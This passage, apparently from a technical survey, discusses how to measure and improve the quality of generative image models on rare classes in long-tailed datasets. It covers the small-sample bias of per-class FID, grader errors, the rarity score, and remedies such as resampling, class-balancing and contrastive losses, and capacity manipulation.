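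### Reading two scores together

Since each score misses something, an evaluator should report at least one that is sensitive to variety and one that judges images individually. The example below uses three classes from CIFAR10-LT with invented results. A single feature describes each image, and its standard deviation among real images is 2 in every class. The classifier accepts an image if its feature is within 4 of the average for real images in that class, so it accepts 95 percent of real images.

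The model's airplanes are off by 0.2 on average and have a standard deviation of 1.9. Its dogs are off by 1 but vary as much as real dogs. Its trucks are right on average but have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The one-feature FID formula and the normal distribution then give these scores:

| Class | Training images | Recognition accuracy | Per-class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 5,000 | 96% | 0.05 |
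| Dogs | 387 | 93% | 1.00 |
| Trucks | 50 | 100% | 2.25 |
| Macro average | | 96% | 1.10 |

Trucks, the rarest class, have the highest accuracy of the three but also the largest distance. Their perfect accuracy is a warning sign, because the classifier would get some real trucks wrong, such as unusual designs or trucks seen from odd angles. Together with the large distance, it suggests that the generated trucks are individually convincing but too alike. The dogs' accuracy is slightly below the 95 percent for real images and their distance is moderate, which suggests that the individual images are somewhat wrong.

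The evaluator should next look at the dog images that the classifier rejected. For the trucks, the evaluator should compare each generated image with its nearest match among the 50 training photographs, to see whether the model is copying those photographs or generating new trucks of the same kind.

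## When does a per-class score mislead, and what does it miss?

A rare class is hard both to learn and to score because few real examples of it exist. The score also depends on a feature network or a grader, which may have trained on few examples of the class too.

### Small samples and FID

When two sets of images come from the same distribution, their means and covariances still differ by chance. FID squares these differences, so they push the score up instead of cancelling out. Suppose each image has d independent features with a variance of 1, and each set has n images, with n much larger than d. The average distance between two such sets is then about

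(2d + d(d + 1)/2) / n

With d features and n images in each set, the means contribute 2d/n to the distance. The rest comes from the covariance matrix, which has d(d + 1)/2 different entries to estimate. With 10 features, two sets of 1,000 images are about 0.075 apart, and two sets of 100 are about 0.75 apart. Inception-v3 has 2,048 features, and a rare class often has fewer images than that. In that case, the formula no longer holds and the error is very large.

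*MorphGen* (Demirel, Fumero and colleagues, 2025) uses microscope images of human cells, where each class is a treatment that suppresses one gene. For five treatments, it reports the FID between generated and real images and between two separate sets of real images, with only 16 images per set.

| Treatment | Real against real | Generated against real |
|---|---|---|
| 789 | 105.55 | 112.65 |
| 862 | 105.39 | 120.66 |
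| 83 | 121.65 | 127.53 |
| 531 | 104.33 | 109.25 |
| 1048 | 119.61 | 112.55 |

The middle column shows that the generated images score only about 5 points worse than real ones on average, and better for one treatment. Without that column, a reader would mistake 127.53 for a complete failure. Demirel and colleagues treat the close match as a sign of high quality, even though they warn that chance can move these scores by 10 to 15 points. A test too noisy to detect moderate faults would also produce a close match.

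Their figures for a common treatment, number 1137, make the second reading more likely. The FID between two sets of 250 real images of it was 20.89, while the model's images scored about 38, or 1.8 times that baseline. For the five treatments with 16 images, the average ratio is only 1.05. Chance error may make up most of both numbers in the 16-image ratio, pulling it towards 1. This is a simpler explanation for the lower ratio than the model drawing the rarer treatments better.

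Demirel and colleagues call this ratio Relative FID and use it as a score. It corrects for some classes being more varied than others, but only if every class has the same number of images. It also depends on which real images supply the baseline. Their model had a Relative FID of 1.42, against 2.09 for the rival model CellFlux, when each used its own version of the data. When both used CellFlux's version, their model scored 2.26, slightly worse than CellFlux.

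Padding the real set doesn't help. Demirel and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies for treatments with fewer than 500 real images, and later said these copies had distorted the real distribution, especially for treatments with fewer than 50 originals.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) avoids most of the problem. The two sets of 250 real images with an FID of 20.89 had a KID of 0.0003, with a spread of 0.0009, correctly indicating no difference. The KID between treatment 1137 and the most similar of three other treatments was 0.0722.

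Sample size also complicates comparisons between overall and per-class FID. *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall FID of 1.68 and an average class FID of 8.44 for a diffusion model trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10. Part of that gap comes from errors that cancel when the classes are pooled, but the overall score also used 60,000 generated images, while each class score used 6,000.

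Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of real ImageNet photographs. Sets of 10,000 and 50,000 had FIDs of 4.13 and 0.85, which fits a chance error of about 41,000/n, where n is the number of images. By that rule, 60,000 perfect images would score 0.7 and 6,000 would score 6.8, so sample size alone could produce about 6 of the 6.8 points in the gap. This rough estimate is probably too high, because one CIFAR-10 class varies much less than all of ImageNet, although the small set of real images in each class adds some error of its own.

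One simple control is to draw a random tenth of the generated images and a random tenth of the real ones, ignoring class, and compute FID again. Any rise above 1.68 comes from the smaller sample. Another option is to compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/n, and extend the line to 1/n = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample. For the two ImageNet subsets, this gives 0.03, close to the correct answer of zero. This method needs thousands of images, so it doesn't work for a class with only 16.

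Comparisons between models are safer when both use the same number of images. Su and colleagues trained a model with labels on only 5,000 images, and its average class FID was 10.09. Sample size can't easily explain why that is worse than 8.44.

### Features that ignore variety

Per-class FID can give the worse of two models a better score even when the samples are the same size. *NoisyTwins* (2023) trained two versions of a GAN on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet. The first added random noise to the code for each class. In the rare classes, it produced nearly identical images or mixed up the classes. The second added a training term meant to keep each class consistent and varied, and its samples shown in the paper look much better.

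| | Noise only | Full method | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average class FID, Inception features | 243.88 | 257.29 | lower |
| Average class FID, CLIP features | 41.20 | 39.37 | lower |
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.67 | higher |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.49 | higher |

The collapsed model scores better than the other model with Inception features, but worse with features from CLIP, which learns from captions instead of a fixed list of labels.

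A per-class score can favor a collapsed model over a varied one if the network that computes the features shrinks differences within the class. Suppose two features describe a class, texture and pose, and pose has a standard deviation of 2 among real images. A collapsed model gets the texture right but always draws the same pose, so its distance is 2² = 4. A varied model gets the poses right, but its texture is off by 0.5, so its distance is 0.25. If the network shrinks differences in pose by a factor of ten, the collapsed model's distance falls to 0.04, below the varied model's 0.25. Training a network to give every cheeseburger the same label encourages it to shrink the differences between cheeseburgers.

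The evidence that CLIP solves the problem is weaker. Its two scores differ by only about 4 percent, and *NoisyTwins* reports no repeated runs for ImageNet-LT. The study also introduced the CLIP score alongside the method that does better on it. On the 2019 edition of iNaturalist, the noise-only version had a very slightly better CLIP score (31.43 against 31.50) despite its lower recall. The difference in recall on ImageNet-LT is stronger evidence of collapse.

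A score is also suspect when it uses the same features the generator was trained to match. Demirel and colleagues trained their model to match the features of OpenPhenom, a network for cell images. They also used OpenPhenom features to test whether generated images help a classifier recognise ten treatments, and accuracy on real images rose from 67.7 to 71.2 percent. Because this test was partly circular, they repeated it with an unrelated network, ResNet18, and accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 45.6 to 49.9 percent.

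Before relying on a feature network, an evaluator can test whether it detects collapse in a given class. The evaluator takes real images of the class, keeps only a group that look alike, duplicates those images to restore the original number, and checks that the score gets clearly worse. If the score barely changes, the network can't detect collapse in that class.

In some GANs, class collapse has a warning sign that can be measured without a feature network. Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, found that in two GAN designs, the largest singular value of a matrix built from the generator's parameters for a class jumped as that class collapsed.

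### Graders that fail on rare classes

A program that grades images can exaggerate the gap between common and rare classes by rejecting correct images of a rare class, or hide the gap by accepting bad ones.

Meituan graded ChineseWord with a text recogniser instead of a multimodal language model because of the risk of the first mistake. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a much wider range of writing. They rendered real sentences in 158 scripts with ordinary fonts, so every image was correct, and asked the models to transcribe them. On the 148 scripts least common on the web, the best models kept character errors to 5 percent or less in only 7.7 percent of sentences.

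The models seldom gave a sign that they had failed. Averaged over all the scripts, 68.4 percent of their answers were in the wrong script and only 6.0 percent were blank. For example, a model shown Gujarati might return text in Devanagari, a related and more common script. Similarly, in Chinese, GPT-4.1 tended to replace rare characters with common ones that look similar. When Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of the characters in each image, the share of Chinese sentences it transcribed almost perfectly rose by more than 20 points. The average gain across all scripts was only 0.7 points.

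Specialised recognisers seem to do better. In *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025), a recogniser needed corrections to 0.1 percent of the text in a set of rare characters, compared with 3.5 percent for printed Chinese in general. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 read 75.7 percent of printed Chinese correctly but 49.1 percent of easily confused characters. In both papers, the specialised recogniser's developers built the test.

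Accepting bad images is the larger problem for stroke errors. A recogniser learns to read characters despite odd fonts, blur and distortion, so it also tends to read a character with a missing stroke as the intended character. *TextVerifier* measured this on the 7,358 generated characters described earlier, of which human annotators had marked 642 as wrong. The last column of the table shows the error rate an evaluator would get from each grader, compared with the true rate of 8.7 percent.

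| Grader | Errors caught, of 642 | False alarms, of 6,716 | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 37 | 57 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78 | 66 | 2.0% |
| PP-OCRv6, confidence below 0.90 | 223 | 140 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 | 1,122 | 20.0% |
| The study's own verifier | 551 | 113 | 9.0% |

The language models received the requested character along with each image, so they only had to judge whether the drawing was correct. GPT-5.6-sol still missed 94 percent of the errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught just over half, but three quarters of the characters it flagged were drawn correctly.

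The effect on a comparison between common and rare classes follows from a short formula. If e is the true error rate, r is the share of errors that the grader catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then

apparent error rate = e · r + (1 − e) · f

For GPT-5.6-sol, r is 0.058 and f is 0.0085. Suppose a generator makes only errors of this kind, on 5 percent of common characters and 80 percent of rare ones. The apparent error rates would be 1.1 and 4.8 percent, so a gap of 75 percentage points would shrink to less than 4. This assumes that the grader is equally good on common and rare characters, but *TextVerifier* doesn't compare these graders by rarity.

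The verifier's training data was also long-tailed. Its real images covered 8,189 characters, with a median of 129 examples per character and a range from one to about 110,000. The researchers added rendered examples until every character had at least 500. They also described each character to the verifier by its components instead of as a single symbol, which raised the share of errors it caught from 65 to 86 percent.

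An evaluator can measure r and f for each frequency band without waiting for human annotators. Characters rendered correctly in a font give the false-alarm rate, and the same characters with a stroke removed or added give the share of errors caught. Solving the formula for e then gives a corrected error rate:

e = (apparent error rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction is useless if r is close to f, as it is for GPT-5.6-sol, because a small mistake in either one changes the answer greatly. Artificial errors are also easier to spot than a generator's own, so some hand-checked images are still necessary.

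### Hard classes and rare classes

A bad class score doesn't show that rarity was the cause. Each cell image has six channels that show different parts of the cell, so the model trained on exactly as many pictures of the nucleus as of the mitochondria. Its FID was still worse for the mitochondria (59.0) than for the nucleus (27.6), mainly because real mitochondria images differ more from one another. Relative to the real baseline, the nucleus scored worse, at 1.69 compared with 1.56 for the mitochondria.

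The sampling method also affects per-class scores. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) used a diffusion model that takes no label and compared ways of steering it towards each CIFAR-10 class, without changing the network or its training data. With an earlier method, which follows the gradients of an image classifier, FID was 73.9 and a classifier recognised the requested class in 77.1 percent of images. With their own method, the figures were 41.4 and 96.6 percent. If steering works better for some classes than for others, the class scores will differ even when the training data is balanced.

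The comparison with a balanced-data model described earlier controls for most of this, provided that both models have the same design, guidance and number of denoising steps and the evaluator scores them against the same real images. These invented figures show why the comparison matters:

| Class | Images in CIFAR10-LT | FID, long-tailed model | FID, balanced model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
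| Birds | 1,796 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Ships | 83 | 22 | 9 | 13 |

Birds have the worse score, but training on long-tailed data worsened the score for ships more than three times as much. Subtracting the balanced model's score from the long-tailed model's also removes much of the sample-size error, which affects both similarly. The balanced training set should have the same total number of images as the long-tailed one, as in the experiments of Khorram and colleagues.

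Training a second model with the class sizes reversed gives an even better test. One model trains on 5,000 airplane images and 50 truck images, and the other on 50 airplane images and 5,000 truck images. Each class then has one score from when it was common and one from when it was rare, and both datasets are the same size.

Varying the imbalance also helps, because the classes stay equally hard. *NoisyTwins* trained an ordinary GAN on versions of CIFAR10-LT in which the largest class was 50, 100 and 200 times the size of the smallest. The GAN's average class FID with CLIP features was 9.61, 11.59 and 19.49, respectively. The score roughly doubled between the least and most imbalanced versions, although the total number of images fell by only about a fifth.

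Nobody has a balanced collection of naturally rare species to train on, but an evaluator can test whether rarity explains a failure by taking a similar-looking common species and cutting it to the same number of photographs. If a model draws a common warbler from five photographs as badly as it draws a rare warbler from five, rarity is enough to explain the failure. If it draws the rare warbler much worse, something else is making that species hard, such as poor photographs or unusual markings.

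### Worst-class scores

Some evaluators report the score of the worst class because an average can conceal a failure on one class. That score may depend on only a few examples. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, examined a test in which language models sort companies' answers to investors into five classes, from strong refusal to strong commitment. Of the 253 answers, 139 were weak commitments and only two were strong refusals. Accuracy on strong refusals can therefore be only 0, 50 or 100 percent, and its standard error at 50 percent is 35 points. The test measures classification rather than generation, but the same arithmetic applies to generators.

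Before ranking the models, Chang and colleagues required the class that decides a score to have at least 50 examples. This keeps the standard error to about 7 points, and it ruled out worst-class accuracy for this test. They kept macro-F1, which averages over classes, but such averages are also sensitive to small classes, though less so. In a plain average of the five class accuracies, getting one more strong refusal right adds 10 points, while getting one more weak commitment right adds 0.14.

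The usual standard error is misleading for very small samples. If a generator fails all ten attempts at a class, √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero, as if the true pass rate were certain. The Wilson interval, which Chang and colleagues use, avoids this. For a pass rate p among n images, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z / (1 + z²/n) · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

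Suppose 7 of 10 generated trucks pass a check. The 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate has a centre of 0.892/1.384 = 0.644 and a margin of 1.416 · √0.0306 = 0.248, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 89 percent.

| Passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 9–91% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |

Picking out the worst class also favours classes that scored badly by chance, as described earlier.

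When a class has too few generated samples, the evaluator can often just generate more, since a model can produce another thousand trucks in a few minutes. That is enough for a recognition test or an exact check, but FID and recall also depend on the number of real trucks. When real examples are the limit, the evaluator can merge similar rare classes into one group, as long as the report gives the group's size. Dropping every class with fewer than 50 examples would make the results more stable, but it would also remove the classes the test was meant to examine.

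### Rare cases without a label

A per-class score covers only the categories that someone has named. If 2 percent of the trucks in a dataset are fire engines and the model never draws one, the score for trucks may hardly change, just as an overall score hardly changes when a model fails on a rare class. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, most models did well on the Latin alphabet as a whole but poorly on some languages that use it, partly because they confuse rare letters such as the Icelandic þ with similar common ones.

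The simplest way to look for such cases is to group the real images of a class by their features and score each group separately. *TextVerifier* found that grouping helps even for a single written character, which can look quite different in print and calligraphy. Its verifier compares each image with several typical forms of the character. Using ten typical forms instead of one raised the verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.789 to 0.844, but using more than ten lowered it slightly. More groups also mean fewer images in each, which brings back the problems of small samples.

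The Rarity Score, which Han, Choi and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no groups. It starts from the same balls around real images as precision and recall, with each ball reaching to the k-th nearest real neighbour. Balls are small where real images are plentiful and large where they are scarce. The score of a generated image is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it:

rarity(x) = smallest r_i for which the distance from x to real image i is at most r_i

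Suppose the real trucks have feature values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 1. The first three have balls of radius 1, and the truck at 10, perhaps a fire engine, has a ball of radius 7. A generated truck at 2.5 has a rarity of 1, and one at 9 has a rarity of 7. One at 20 lies outside every ball and gets no score, so complete failures don't count as rare.

A generated truck at 5 also has a rarity of 7, although it resembles neither the ordinary trucks nor the fire engine. A high score can therefore mean either a rare truck or a malformed one, and someone has to look at the image to tell which. The score also ranks only images the model has produced. To find what is missing, the evaluator can also compute it for held-out real images and compare the two distributions. If a tenth of the real trucks have high rarity and almost none of the generated ones do, the model is leaving out unusual trucks. The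 real images with the highest scores show which kinds of truck to check for.

RAIGen, a 2026 method, looks for rare attributes in the generator's internal activations. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these activations in terms of many units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each unit tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a style of clothing. RAIGen ranks the units by how rarely they are active and how distinct their meaning is from that of the others. A person can then name the attribute behind a highly ranked unit by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

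This can reveal attributes nobody thought to list, but only if the generator represents them. If a model has learned nothing about fire engines, no unit will represent them. Comparing real and generated images can still expose that gap, provided the real set contains some fire engines and the feature network can distinguish them from other trucks. Once someone has named the missing kind, the next test can include it as a separate class.

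## Which remedies help rare classes, and what do they cost?

Each remedy for rare-class failure changes a suspected cause, so trying the remedy also tests that explanation. If a model fails on rare classes only because it sees them in too few training steps, including them in more steps should help.

### Showing rare images more often

Class-balanced resampling draws every class equally often. A milder version draws each class in proportion to the square root of its size. Qin and colleagues tried both on CIFAR100-LT, along with two kinds of augmentation, which creates distorted variants of training images.

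| Training on CIFAR100-LT | FID | Recall | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.38 | 0.52 | 13.11 |
| Full resampling | 10.50 | 0.49 | 12.60 |
| Square-root resampling | 9.72 | 0.47 | 13.47 |
| Augmentation with DiffAug | 9.19 | 0.47 | 11.56 |
| Augmentation with ADA | 6.16 | 0.57 | 12.71 |

Both kinds of resampling made FID worse. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a class has training images x_1 to x_n. Given a noisy image x_t and the class label, the lowest possible training loss comes from estimating the clean image as a weighted average of those n images:

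best estimate = Σ w_i · x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √a_t · x_i‖² / (2(1 − a_t)))

Near the end of sampling, when little noise remains, one weight is almost 1 and the estimate is a copy of a training image. Showing the five worms more often doesn't change this formula, since the increase is the same for all five. It only gives the network more chances to learn to copy them. Even square-root resampling would show each worm picture about 9,800 times in the 150,000-step training run described earlier, more than five times as often as ordinary training.

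The slightly higher Inception Score with square-root resampling fits this explanation, because copies of real photographs are easy to recognise. Some of the damage may also be to the common classes, which get less training.

ADA adds variety without changing any class's share of the data, and it improved FID by more than a point. ADA also gives the network the distortion settings as an input, so the network can learn to leave the distortions out of the images it generates. Qin and colleagues applied DiffAug without such an input, which may be why it made their results worse. ADA's success supports the view that rare classes lack distinct images, although these pooled scores don't show which classes improved.

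### Pulling predictions together

Qin and colleagues proposed a loss that helps a model apply what it learns from common classes to rare ones. During training, the program adds noise to a picture, say of a worm, and predicts that noise twice, once with the label "worm" and once with a random label. The usual loss compares the "worm" prediction with the true noise, and an extra term penalises the difference between the two predictions.

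Write ε for the true noise, ε_y for the prediction with the true label and ε_y' for the prediction with the random one. The loss for one image is then

‖ε_y − ε‖² + τt · (‖ε_y − sg(ε_y')‖² + ¼ · ‖sg(ε_y) − ε_y'‖²)

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the value in its brackets as a constant during weight updates. The first term inside the large brackets therefore changes only the true label's prediction, and the second changes only the random label's prediction, at a quarter of the strength.

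Qin and colleagues added the stop-gradient because the model could otherwise give the same output for every label, which would reduce the extra term to zero. But the stop-gradient doesn't rule out that solution. With equal weights, the two terms together would give the same gradients as a plain squared difference, so the unequal weights only weaken one side of the pull. Removing that side altogether gave a worse FID (8.84 against 8.30, in a test with fewer images).

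The factor τt makes the pull stronger at noisier steps. With τ = 0.001, the pull's weight rises from 0.001 at the cleanest step to 1 at the noisiest, where pictures of different classes are most alike.

The random labels can be drawn in the class proportions of the training data, in equal proportions, or in a square-root compromise between the two. With training proportions, a worm picture's second label is usually a more common class. With equal proportions, "worm" is the random label in 1 percent of draws instead of 0.046 percent. FID on CIFAR100-LT was 6.26 with training proportions, 6.10 with equal ones and 6.00 with the compromise.

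Equal proportions also raised recall to 0.64, but the printed samples of a class with 27 training images became more alike as the label distribution became more balanced. Recall over all hundred classes did not reflect this loss of variety. Qin and colleagues used training proportions for their main results.

Adding ADA to the class-balancing loss lowered FID to 5.81, though ADA alone reached 6.16. In the per-class comparison, the loss helped most consistently in classes with fewer than about 77 training images, and the rarest classes gained the most.

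Other groups got mixed results with the same loss. Rodriguez and colleagues measured an improvement from 7.70 to 6.02 on CIFAR100-LT. *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost none, from 10.16 to 10.05. At a thousandfold imbalance, the loss produced worse trucks than the ordinary model, with an FID about 10 percent higher, and one other earlier remedy also did worse than the ordinary model on trucks.

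The strength of the pull also needs careful tuning. In *DiffuLT* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the default strength lowered FID from 7.17 with no remedy to 5.37. FID rose to 10.41 at three times that strength and 19.51 at five times, both worse than with no remedy.

### Pushing classes apart

The method of Rodriguez and colleagues, CORAL, acts on the features in the U-Net's bottleneck, where they had seen rare classes overlap with common ones. A small added layer turns each image's bottleneck features into a vector z of length 1. A supervised contrastive loss then rewards the network when vectors from the same class are close together and vectors from different classes are far apart. For image i in a batch, the loss is

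−(average over same-class images p) log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_s / τ)]

The sum covers every other image s in the batch, and τ (a different constant from the one above) controls how strongly close neighbours affect the loss. After training, the extra layer isn't needed to generate images.

For the rarest classes, this loss almost entirely pushes images away from others. In CIFAR100-LT, two worm images would appear in the same batch of 128 only about 200 times in 150,000 steps. In any other batch, a worm image has no second worm to pull it closer, but it still appears in the sums for other images, which push it away.

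CORAL lowered FID from 7.70 to 5.37 on CIFAR100-LT and from 6.17 to 5.32 on CIFAR10-LT. On CIFAR10-LT, it improved on the ordinary model in every class, including the common ones. However, it slows training, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge.

An improvement in overall FID doesn't establish that a method fixed something specific to imbalance. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested both losses on balanced data, and their scores give these percentage reductions in FID:

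| Training data | Class-balancing loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 6% | 14% |
| CIFAR10-LT, r = 0.01 | 9% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 14% | 27% |
| CIFAR100-LT, r = 0.01 | 22% | 30% |

The contrastive loss helped nearly as much when no class was rare. Much of its benefit therefore seems to come from improving training in general, while the benefit of the class-balancing loss depends more on imbalance.

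### How can opposite losses both help?

It may help for classes to share information when an image is very noisy and separate as it becomes clear. Early sampling steps settle the rough layout of a picture, which a worm and a snake might share, and later steps add the details that distinguish them. The two methods already differ in this way, since the class-balancing loss is strongest at the noisiest steps, while CORAL gives its contrastive loss about 3.5 times as much weight at the cleanest steps as at the noisiest.

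Chen and colleagues designed a method around this idea. When they generated images of different classes from the same starting noise, the coarse parts of the pictures were similar in the early steps. Their alignment loss therefore pulls the prediction with a label towards the prediction without one:

alignment loss = (t/T) · ‖prediction with label − prediction without label‖²

Here T is the total number of steps, so the pull is strongest at high noise. A separate loss pushes apart the features of all images in a batch, whatever their class, when the network receives no label. Chen and colleagues left labels out of this push because of a shortcut. If h is the network's features, x the image and c its class, the information in the features splits into two parts:

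I(h; x, c) = I(h; c) + I(h; x | c)

I(h; c) measures how well the features identify the class, and I(h; x | c) measures how well they distinguish images within it. A network could raise their sum by making the classes distinct while giving every worm the same features. Without labels, it has to distinguish individual images. The same argument counts against supervised contrastive losses like CORAL's, which pull images of the same class together. CORAL still raised recall on CIFAR100-LT from 0.50 to 0.59, but that score covers all classes and might not reflect recall on the rarest.

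The losses act on different parts of the network, so a model could also keep its classes distinct in the bottleneck and still make similar predictions for very noisy images. Or the direction may matter less than it seems, and any mild extra constraint may help by making the training images harder to memorise. The gains on balanced data and the success of ADA are consistent with this second explanation.

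Existing tests don't separate these explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues varied how quickly their loss weakens as noise increases and concluded that it works best near the end of denoising, but their formula always gives the cleaner steps more weight, so they never tried the reverse. A better experiment would swap the two schedules, with the contrastive loss strongest at high noise and the class-balancing loss strongest at low noise. If timing is the explanation, both losses should work less well. Training with the contrastive loss on randomly shuffled labels would test the third explanation, since it constrains the network without separating real classes. Each model would need to be scored on its rare classes and checked for copies.

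### Sharing the layout in GANs

Work on GANs offers some support for sharing layout, but not detail, across classes. Khorram and colleagues changed a GAN so that the layers that produce a coarse 8-by-8-pixel image receive no class label. A second training objective scores these coarse images without regard to class. The later layers receive the label and add detail. Every image of a common class therefore helps train the layers that lay out images of rare classes.

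On a dataset of animal faces 64 pixels wide, FID for the rare classes was 48.4 when the network shared layers up to 8 by 8 pixels, 50.3 up to 16 by 16, and 64.9 up to 32 by 32, where the network receives the label too late for it to change much.

Khorram and colleagues also compared their method with three others on CIFAR10-LT at r = 0.01. Transitional training, from Shahbazi and colleagues, starts without labels and introduces them gradually. Group spectral regularisation limits the growth of parameters linked to collapse. The third method comes from *NoisyTwins*.

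| Training method | FID, all classes | FID, four rarest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Transitional training | 11.3 | 20.6 |
| Group spectral regularisation | 8.4 | 24.3 |
| *NoisyTwins* | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Shared coarse layers | 6.8 | 13.4 |

Group spectral regularisation improved the overall score but did not help the four rarest classes. Transitional training helped those classes but made the overall score worse, so judging either method by its overall score alone would give the wrong idea of its effect on rare classes.

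At an imbalance of fifty to one, sharing coarse layers cut FID for the four rarest classes from 21.4 to 11.8, while overall FID improved only from 6.5 to 6.1. The table has no separate score for common classes, so they could have become slightly worse.

An improvement in overall FID can also come mostly from common classes. This may be true of Song and colleagues' reweighted flow-matching method, because they measured its improvement mainly against a long-tailed test set.

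### Choosing which classes share

Borrowing from an unrelated class could teach a model the wrong things. In *Long-Tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) consider how similar images are when transferring information. In ordinary training, the target for a noisy picture of a tulip is always the original picture. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, oriented calibration can instead use a similar image from a common class as the target.

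Rodriguez and colleagues found that it improved FID on CIFAR100-LT from 7.70 to 6.78 but worsened it on CIFAR10-LT from 6.17 to 7.01. The difference may arise because CIFAR-10 has few closely related classes to transfer from, though airplanes could still help with ships, and cars with trucks. The tulips it generated also looked like other kinds of flower.

PoGDiff (Wang et al.) uses almost the same extra term as the class-balancing loss, but takes the second caption from training images that resemble the current one. It also makes the pull stronger for rare captions and weaker when the two images show different people. For example, if two images have a similarity of 0.4, the pull might be scaled by 0.4 for the same person and by 0.4² = 0.16 for different people.

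Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 976 portraits of 223 people, with 30 of each common person and 2 of each rare one. They computed FID separately for each person, using features from a face-recognition network, and averaged the results. GPT-4o rated the generated images from 0 to 10 on how much they looked like the right person.

| Fine-tuning method | FID, all people | FID, rare people | Likeness, rare people |
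|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.67 | 11.67 | 3.6 |
| Class-balancing loss | 7.18 | 11.12 | 1.7 |
| Oriented calibration | 7.61 | 11.64 | 3.9 |
| PoGDiff | 6.03 | 10.16 | 8.0 |

The class-balancing loss improved FID even for rare people, but it halved their likeness score, and some of the generated portraits had the wrong gender. Across all people, likeness fell from 4.9 to 3.1, so it fell for common people too. On another set of faces, the loss improved FID for all people from 7.18 to 6.96 but worsened it for rare people from 12.23 to 12.72. Wang and colleagues blame the random choice of captions, which pulls unrelated faces together.

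PoGDiff's scores need a check for memorisation. A model that copied a person's two training photographs would get an excellent likeness score and would also do well on Wang and colleagues' new diversity measure, which counts how many of a person's training photographs closely resemble at least one generated image.

*DiffuLT* reports a more direct test of whether images from common classes help. Shao and colleagues trained generators on all the images from the medium and rare classes of CIFAR100-LT, plus a varying share of the images from the common classes. They then generated images of only the medium and rare classes, added them to a classifier's training data, and measured its accuracy on those classes. Accuracy was 25.0 percent with no generated images, 26.0 percent when the generator was trained without the common classes, and 32.8 percent when it was trained on all their images. Including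 the common classes therefore accounted for 6.8 of the 7.8 percentage points gained.

This seems to conflict with the piano and submarine experiment, in which removing pictures of the common object raised success. Common images may both help and hurt rare classes. A network can learn about edges, lighting and backgrounds from them, which rare classes also need, but the common images also compete for weights that the rare classes use differently. The experiments also measured different abilities. One tested whether a model could put two objects in the same picture, and the other tested how useful the pictures were to a classifier.

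Similarity between classes can also be a problem. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* points out that the class-balancing loss and *DiffuLT* were shown to work on natural photographs, whose classes differ more than those of skin-lesion images. If two diseases look almost alike, features borrowed from the common one could remove the signs that identify the rare one.

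### Reserving part of the network

Hong and colleagues suspected that common classes take up too much of a network's capacity. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR100-LT and removed the 10 percent of its parameters with the smallest values. The loss was similar across classes before the removal, but then rose by a larger percentage for rare classes. They inferred that the network had stored those classes in its smallest parameters. Memorised details might be fragile for other reasons, so the test supports this inference but doesn't prove it.

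Their remedy, Capacity Manipulation, splits each weight matrix W into a general part and a small part for rare classes:

W = W_g + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so their product can represent only a limited set of changes. An extra loss compares the full network's prediction with the prediction from W_g alone. It penalises any difference for common classes, so that W_g learns to generate them without BA, and rewards a difference for rare classes, so that BA stores what the network learns about them. In CIFAR100-LT, the net weight on the squared difference would be about +4.6 for apples and −4.3 for worms. On balanced data, it would be zero for every class.

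After training, the program adds the two parts of the weights together, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. On CIFAR100-LT, FID fell from 10.16 to 7.52. Splitting the weights while using the class-balancing loss gave no improvement (10.23), so the gain depends on the new loss, not just the split.

Hong and colleagues also trained on portraits with 100 times as many women as men. FID improved from 16.43 to 12.79 for the men and slightly, from 7.14 to 6.82, for the women. This is good evidence that the method helped the rare class without hurting the common one, although it covers only two classes. On CIFAR100-LT, the method also improved results for the rarest third of classes without worsening them for the most common third.

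The result fits the idea that models learn rare classes poorly because those classes share weights with common ones. Giving rare classes partly separate weights may also let Adam enlarge their updates, as it does for rare tokens in a language model. The paper's theory predicts less harm when a rare class resembles a common one, because both then push the shared weights in similar directions.

### Training classifiers on generated images

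Many researchers want better images of rare classes to train classifiers. In Qin and colleagues' classifier test, described earlier, images from their class-balancing model raised recall from 39 to 47 percent, 3 points more than images from an ordinary diffusion model did. Balanced real data gave 67 percent recall, so the class-balancing model closed a little over a quarter of the gap.

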